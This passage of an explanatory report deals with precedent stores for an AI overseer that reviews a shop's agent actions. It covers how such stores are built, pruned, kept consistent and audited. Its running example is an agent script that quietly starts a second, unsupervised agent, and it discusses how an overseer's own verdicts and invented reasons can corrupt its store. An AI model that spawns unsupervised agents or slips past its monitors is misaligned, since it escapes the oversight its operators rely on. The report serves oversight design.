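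The managers would need roughly 200 actions per version to distinguish reliably between 80% and 90% accuracy. Those actions need to cover many different kinds of hidden behaviour, with a few of each. Two hundred scripts that all start a second agent would provide little more information than one, because an overseer that understands the problem in one script will probably recognise it in the others.

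## How should a precedent store be built and maintained?

If the shop's store grows only from the actions its agents propose, nobody decides a new kind of case until one arrives. The managers can avoid this by inventing cases and deciding them before any agent acts.

### Making up cases in advance

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a procedure for building a store of cases that show how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests. They tried it on requests for legal advice. The procedure has four steps:

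1. Collect seed cases. The researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users sells data about them and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. Ask experts which details matter. Twenty legal experts met online in six small workshops. They discussed which of five responses would suit each question: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, or a follow-up question. Feng and colleagues collected 28 dimensions that affected the experts' choices, such as whether the game's users include children.
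3. Generate variations. GPT-4 receives a seed case, a dimension and a number, and rewrites the case that many times. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data for themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.
4. Ask the public. Crowd workers rate how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also correct generated cases that make no sense.

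The trial produced cases and dimensions, but the researchers had not yet piloted the public judgments when they presented these results. The trial therefore doesn't show whether a finished store would improve a chatbot's answers.

The procedure relies on experts to find the relevant details and on the public to set the standard, but people without legal training may not recognise bad legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023. Attorneys who read a sample of the conversations found that the chatbots failed to ask for relevant facts and sometimes gave dangerous advice. A crowd worker might rate the same answers highly because they read well. This is less of a problem for the shop because its managers have the authority to set the standard and can ask their engineers what a command would do.

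The audit also shows how quickly a standard can change. Early chatbots avoided giving legal advice, but AI companies have since changed their models to refuse less. Labels that reflected the caution of 2023 could now be obsolete, so each precedent needs a date.

The number of variations also grows quickly. If all 28 dimensions applied to all 33 seed cases, three variations per dimension for each seed case would make 2,772 cases. Rating five responses to each case on three scales would take 41,580 ratings, even with one rater per case. Because each variation changes a single dimension, the store would still contain few combinations of unusual details.

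Someone has to choose which cases are worth deciding. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome or if the description leaves out important details. Cases that divide the reviewers can still be useful to an overseer if the store labels them "escalate".

The method adds cases close to those that somebody has already thought of. Feng and colleagues leave to future work any requests that are far from every existing case. The shop's managers could use the method to explore database changes thoroughly and still not produce a case about a script that starts a second agent, unless an expert suggested supervision as a dimension.

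### Near-identical cases with opposite verdicts

Precedents 1 and 2 differ in both reversibility and credentials, so the verdicts alone don't show which difference mattered.

The new product descriptions are a better comparison because they have the same factors as Precedent 1 plus the borrowed password. If a reviewer blocks that change, only the password can explain the different verdict. If the reviewer approves it, the managers learn that a borrowed password isn't always enough to block a change.

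*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) gives an example from criminal law in which the only stored case is a homicide conviction. The paper's method then predicts "guilty" for every homicide, whatever else happened. Adding one acquittal for homicide in self-defence changes the prediction for all later cases with both features. Adding an acquittal in an unrelated case would not have changed those predictions.

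Contrasting cases can also test the reasons reviewers record. A precedent with a recorded reason settles more cases than a bare verdict would, but it can settle some of them wrongly if the reason is too broad. Precedent 1's reason implies that reversibility alone outweighed "live data".

But the reviewer never had to decide whether reversibility alone was enough, because the user had requested the change. Before accepting the reason, the store's software could show the reviewer the same action without the request. If the reviewer would block that version, the reason should be "requested and reversible". This check takes a minute and would have prevented the managers' trouble with the misspelled category names.

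Some ways of choosing precedents lose these pairs. AgentAuditor's clustering keeps only the record nearest the centre of each group. Two nearly identical cases usually fall into the same group, so usually at most one of them enters the store.

### Deleting cases without losing coverage

When Smyth and Keane studied deleting cases in 1995, their main concern was that a large store is slow to search. Computers can now search thousands of embeddings almost instantly, but redundant cases still give people more records to check, and an overseer that reads three precedents gains little if all three are copies of the same decision.

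A careless deletion can leave a kind of case that no remaining precedent covers. Smyth and Keane therefore sort cases by what each contributes to coverage:

- A **pivotal** case is one that no other case covers.
- An **auxiliary** case adds nothing, because another case covers everything it covers and more.
- **Support** cases form a group in which each member covers the same cases, so the store needs only one of them.
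- A **spanning** case connects areas that other cases already cover separately.

In the following example, the overseer gives a new action the label of a stored case if the two are similar enough. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold, so one case can cover another without being covered by it.

| Stored case | Cases it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A. Deactivate discount codes | A, B | pivotal |
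| B. Hide a discontinued product | B, C | spanning |
| C. Correct a stock level | C | auxiliary |
| D. Import a supplier's stock list | C, D | pivotal |
| E. Email a customer about a delay | E, F | support |
| F. Email a customer about a refund | E, F | support |

Smyth and Keane delete auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only if nothing else is left. Here the shop would delete C, then either E or F, then B. If it keeps F, the remaining cases A, D and F still cover all six original cases. F is now pivotal too, so any further deletion would reduce coverage.

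They tested this order on a program that estimated the value of houses. It began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store up to 75 as it learned. With their deletion order, the program could still solve every problem at the end. It could solve only 86% with random deletion, and 80% when it deleted the cases that saved it the least computing time.

The 80% figure is a warning for overseers because a measure of time saved gives a low score to cases that the program seldom uses, even if no other case can replace them. In a precedent store, a seldom-used case may be the only one about a rare and serious harm.

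Smyth and Keane's deletion order doesn't guarantee that every store keeps its coverage. *Remembering to Add* instead proposes building a smaller store by choosing which cases to add, which guarantees a minimum level of coverage. Both methods measure coverage on known cases, while Leake and Wilson argue for tying maintenance more directly to how well the system performs. Before deleting anything, the shop could run last month's actions through the smaller store and see which verdicts change.

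### Deleting cases that look like mistakes

Smyth and Keane note that pivotal cases are generally outliers. Many labelling mistakes are outliers too, and a rule that Dennis Wilson published in 1972 removes them. For each stored case, a program finds the nearest neighbours, often three, and deletes the case if most of them have the opposite label. This works well for careless slips, since one "block" among a hundred nearly identical approvals is probably a mistake.

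However, the first correct example of a new harm can look exactly like a mislabelled one. Suppose a reviewer blocks the script that starts a second agent. Its three nearest neighbours in the store are approved changes to discount codes, so Wilson's rule deletes it. A blocked script survives only if at least two of its three nearest neighbours are also blocked, which means the store must hold three such scripts at once. If the shop runs the rule every night and the scripts arrive weeks apart, each one will be deleted before the next arrives.

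If the store records only the shop's five factors for each case, the script and Precedent 1 have identical descriptions but opposite labels. Paulino-Passos and Toni call a store with such a pair incoherent. The cause may be a recording error or a vocabulary that lacks a factor for the difference. In their example, two people committed homicide but only one was found guilty, perhaps because the other was a minor.

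Such a clash is therefore one of the few signs that a factor is missing, and automatic deletion would remove it. The shop should use Wilson's rule only to choose cases for a person to examine. That person can correct the label if it is wrong, or name the missing factor if the label is right.

### Keeping up with spam

Spam filters provide some of the best evidence on maintaining a store, because spammers keep changing their emails to get past the filters. In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) tested ECUE, a filter that stores a person's past emails, labelled "spam" or "legitimate". It classifies each new email by a weighted vote of the three most similar stored emails.

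ECUE begins by removing stored emails that cause others to be misclassified, whereas Wilson's rule removes emails that are themselves misclassified. A lone example of a new harm is more likely to be kept under ECUE's method, because one vote out of three rarely causes a mistake. It also rarely prevents one, so an overseer that only counts votes could keep the blocked script in its store and still approve another like it.

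ECUE then updates itself daily by storing the emails it got wrong, with their correct labels. Each month it also reselects the features it uses to compare emails, so it can include those that have only recently become useful.

The researchers used two collections of 10,000 emails, each covering a year. The first 1,000 emails formed the initial store, and the filter classified the rest in date order. They compared ECUE with two alternatives:

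- A sliding window replaced the whole store every month with 500 recent spam emails and 500 recent legitimate ones.
- An ensemble combined up to ten classifiers, each built from emails of a different period. When it added a new classifier, it dropped those that had done worse than average on recent emails.

| | Legitimate emails blocked | Spam let through | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECUE, collection 1 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
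| Ensemble, collection 1 | 12.7% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Sliding window, collection 1 | 24.7% | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| ECUE, collection 2 | 7.2% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Ensemble, collection 2 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Sliding window, collection 2 | 18.5% | 9.2% | 13.9% |

The sliding window held the most recent emails but made about twice as many errors as ECUE. Old emails evidently remained useful, so age alone is a poor reason to delete a precedent. The differences between ECUE and the ensemble in this table are not statistically significant, and both did clearly better with updates than without.

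Blocking a legitimate email is usually worse than letting spam through, so the researchers also tested stricter settings for marking an email as spam. With these settings, ECUE blocked 2.2% and 2.3% of legitimate emails in the two collections, while the ensemble blocked 1.2% and 0.6%. But the ensemble let through so much spam that its average error was 10.0% and 19.2%, compared with 4.7% and 7.2% for ECUE. An overseer's managers face the same trade-off, except that for them a wrong approval usually does more damage than a wrong block.

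*A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, 2005) found that both adding cases and choosing new features helped. The choice of features is especially relevant to new behaviour. A spam filter can find a new feature automatically because the full text of every email is available and people have already labelled the emails. If the shop's records contain only five factors, no program can recover a sixth from them. The shop should therefore keep the full script with each precedent, so that someone who adds a factor can check the old cases for it.

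The same update policy will probably work less well in an overseer, for two reasons. The experiment supplied a correct label for every email, whereas an overseer's wrong approval may go unnoticed for months. The policy also keeps old cases that contradict new ones, which works if spammers invent a new kind of message but not if the managers ban something they used to allow.

Keeping every mistake also makes the store grow. In a later spam experiment, the store grew by more than 30%, so it has to be pruned as cases are added.

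### When precedents contradict each other

Suppose a reviewer who has never seen Precedent 1 blocks the correction of the misspelled category names and gives "live data" as the reason. The store is now inconsistent, and the reason model gives no sensible answer to any later case.

Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a solution that Horty had suggested. A new decision may leave existing inconsistencies in place, but it must not create another. If Γ is the store, *c* is a new decision with its reason, and inc lists the pairs of reasons that the store ranks both ways, *c* is permitted when

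inc(Γ ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

With many factors, a program can't compare every possible pair of reasons, but Canavotto proves that it doesn't have to. A decision is forbidden exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter, defined as follows:

- A **defeater** is a precedent with the opposite label whose reason is present in the new case, and which itself contained the reason for the new decision.
- A **supporter** is a precedent with the same label whose reason is part of the reason for the new decision, and which contained every opposing factor that the new case has.

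The table applies this test to two new actions. The user has requested the product photos, but nobody has requested the spelling correction. Both actions are reversible and change live data.

| New action | Possible decision | Defeater | Supporter | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photos | approve, because reversible | category names | discount codes | yes |
| Product photos | block, because of live data | discount codes | none | no |
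| Spelling correction | approve, because reversible | category names | discount codes | yes |
| Spelling correction | block, because of live data | discount codes | category names | yes |

The overseer must approve the photos. The decision on the category names can't support blocking the photos, because the user requested them and nobody had requested the change to the names. The spelling correction is unsettled, so the overseer can escalate it. The contradiction therefore affects only unrequested changes, and the overseer can still use the rest of the store.

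Canavotto also proves that at least one decision is always permitted, so an overseer never has to both approve and block the same action. The test is fast enough for a large store. With 500 approvals and 500 blocks, checking one decision takes at most 1,500 comparisons, even though CATO's 26 factors allow 67 million pairs of opposing reasons.

If the precedents permit both outcomes, Canavotto suggests preferring the decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This seems risky for an overseer because the counts depend on how many near-copies of each decision the store holds. It would be better to ask the managers which of the two precedents is wrong.

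### Who can overrule a precedent?

Courts resolve many contradictions between decisions by looking at who made each one and when. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secrets law. In all the cases, the plaintiff had taken security measures, and competitors could have learned the secret by taking the product apart.

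| | Plaintiff had disclosed the secret | Defendant had used deception | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | yes | no | plaintiff |
| Case 2 | no | yes | defendant |
| Case 3 | yes | yes | not yet decided |

The plaintiff won Case 1 but lost Case 2, despite having a stronger case in Case 2. Under the result model, Case 1 requires a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, while Case 2 requires a win for the defendant, and the facts alone can't resolve this conflict.

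In Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), *When Precedents Clash*, the same researchers define a procedure based on the practice of common-law courts:

1. Find the relevant earlier decisions by courts whose rulings bind the present court.
2. Remove any that a court with the power to do so has since overruled.
3. Remove any that the present court itself made in ignorance of a binding precedent.
4. From the decisions that remain, follow the most recent one by the highest court.

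The procedure always gives a single answer if at least one decision remains and no two from the highest court were made at the same time. Di Florio and colleagues suggest treating decisions made on the same day or in the same week as simultaneous, since the judges in one case couldn't have read the ruling in the other.

Their model is based on the civil courts of England and Wales. A higher court can always overrule a lower one, and a lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if the higher court overlooked a precedent. The Supreme Court sits in a larger panel than usual when it overrules itself. The roughly 170 County Courts at the bottom decide cases, but their decisions don't bind other courts.

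The shop could copy this arrangement. Its managers' decisions would bind the reviewers, and the reviewers' decisions would bind the overseer. The overseer's verdicts would bind nobody, like those of a County Court. Reversing a manager's decision might require two managers. Each record would need the decision-maker's name and rank, the date, the earlier precedents they had seen, and any precedent the decision overrules. The list of precedents seen would show, for example, that the reviewer who blocked the category names didn't know about Precedent 1.

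The rank of whoever set a precedent should matter only when two precedents really conflict. A reviewer who blocks a script because it starts an unsupervised agent has identified a relevant difference from what the managers approved earlier, and doesn't need the power to overrule them. But if the reviewer senses a danger and can't name it, the managers' approval stands until they look at the case again. The reviewer therefore needs a quick way to reach them.

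Overruling also makes it riskier to delete redundant cases. Under the result model, Precedent 1 covers the approval of the new delivery times, so Smyth and Keane's method could delete that approval as auxiliary. Suppose the managers then ban untested commands on live data and withdraw Precedent 1. The approval would still be correct, because the agent had tested the change to the delivery times, but the store would no longer contain it. The shop should move redundant cases to an archive and check the archive whenever it withdraws a precedent.

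### Why the overseer shouldn't add its own verdicts

An overseer decides far more cases than people do, so its own verdicts could supply many more precedents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on three agents that looked up their own past work when given a new task. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and completed between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The table shows the percentage they got right.

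| What the agent added to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All its own work | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model accepted | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent repeated its earlier output. If that output was wrong, the agent repeated the mistake, stored the result and became more likely to repeat it again.

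Having a language model check the work helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent did worse with this check than when it stored nothing new. The last row of the table represents human review, which the researchers simulated by comparing each result with the correct answer, so it shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, though the researchers saw the same trends with larger models. However, these agents were performing tasks, not judging other agents.

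In an overseer that counts votes, one mistake could spread quickly. Case law grounding retrieves 15 precedents. If a reviewer mistakenly approves one harmful action and the overseer stores each verdict that follows from it, near-copies of that approval could soon fill all 15 places. If a person then added one correct "block", it would be outvoted 14 to 1.

Under the result model of legal precedent, storing a verdict that the existing cases already require changes no later verdict. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that their original method lacks this property, which logicians call cautious monotonicity, so adding one of its own correct predictions to the store can change its prediction for a different case.

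They then define a version that does have the property. It is equivalent to keeping only cases that are "surprising", meaning that the other cases would have led to the opposite outcome, and "sufficient", meaning that storing the case corrects this. ECUE follows a similar principle by storing only the emails it misclassified. An overseer can't apply this principle to its own verdicts unless someone else tells it which were wrong.

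Under the reason model, even a correct verdict can do damage if the overseer makes up the reason. Precedent 1 requires approval of the new delivery times because the change is reversible. If the overseer approves the change but stores "tested" as the reason, the store then ranks "tested" above "live data". The overseer must later approve a tested but irreversible change to live data that nobody requested, even though no person ever decided that such a change should be approved.

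The shop should therefore keep the overseer's verdicts in a separate log, marked as the overseer's. A verdict can become a precedent only after a person has decided the same case without seeing the overseer's verdict and has written down the reason. Only named reviewers should be able to add precedents or change labels. These restrictions also give some protection against deliberate tampering.

### Finding wrong labels

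People make mistakes too, and in AgentAuditor's test, wrong labels on a quarter of the precedents removed most of the store's benefit. The simplest audit is to have a second reviewer decide the case without seeing the label or reason.

Suppose a second reviewer relabels a store of 1,000 precedents, each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two reviewers will disagree on about 95 cases. In about half of these the store's label will be wrong, and in the other half the second reviewer will be wrong, so a third person has to settle them. Only two or three wrong labels will go unnoticed because both reviewers made the same mistake.

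The real number will be higher, because reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. Two reviewers who read only the five factors will both miss the second agent. They will also both be misled if neither knows that hiding a product sends a cancellation notice to customers. The auditor should therefore see the full script and what happened after the action ran.

If the shop can't check every precedent twice, it should begin with the cases that Wilson's rule would have deleted and the pivotal cases that cover the most others. It should also include the precedents the overseer has relied on most often in recent weeks, plus a random sample to catch mistakes the other selections would miss.

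When an audit finds a wrong label, the managers should correct it and look up which past verdicts relied on that precedent, since some of the approved actions may need undoing. They should also rerun a few of those cases with the corrected label. In the refund experiment, some models hardly responded to reversed labels, so an overseer might keep approving the same action after the correction. If it does, the managers would need a written rule or a program that enforces the label.
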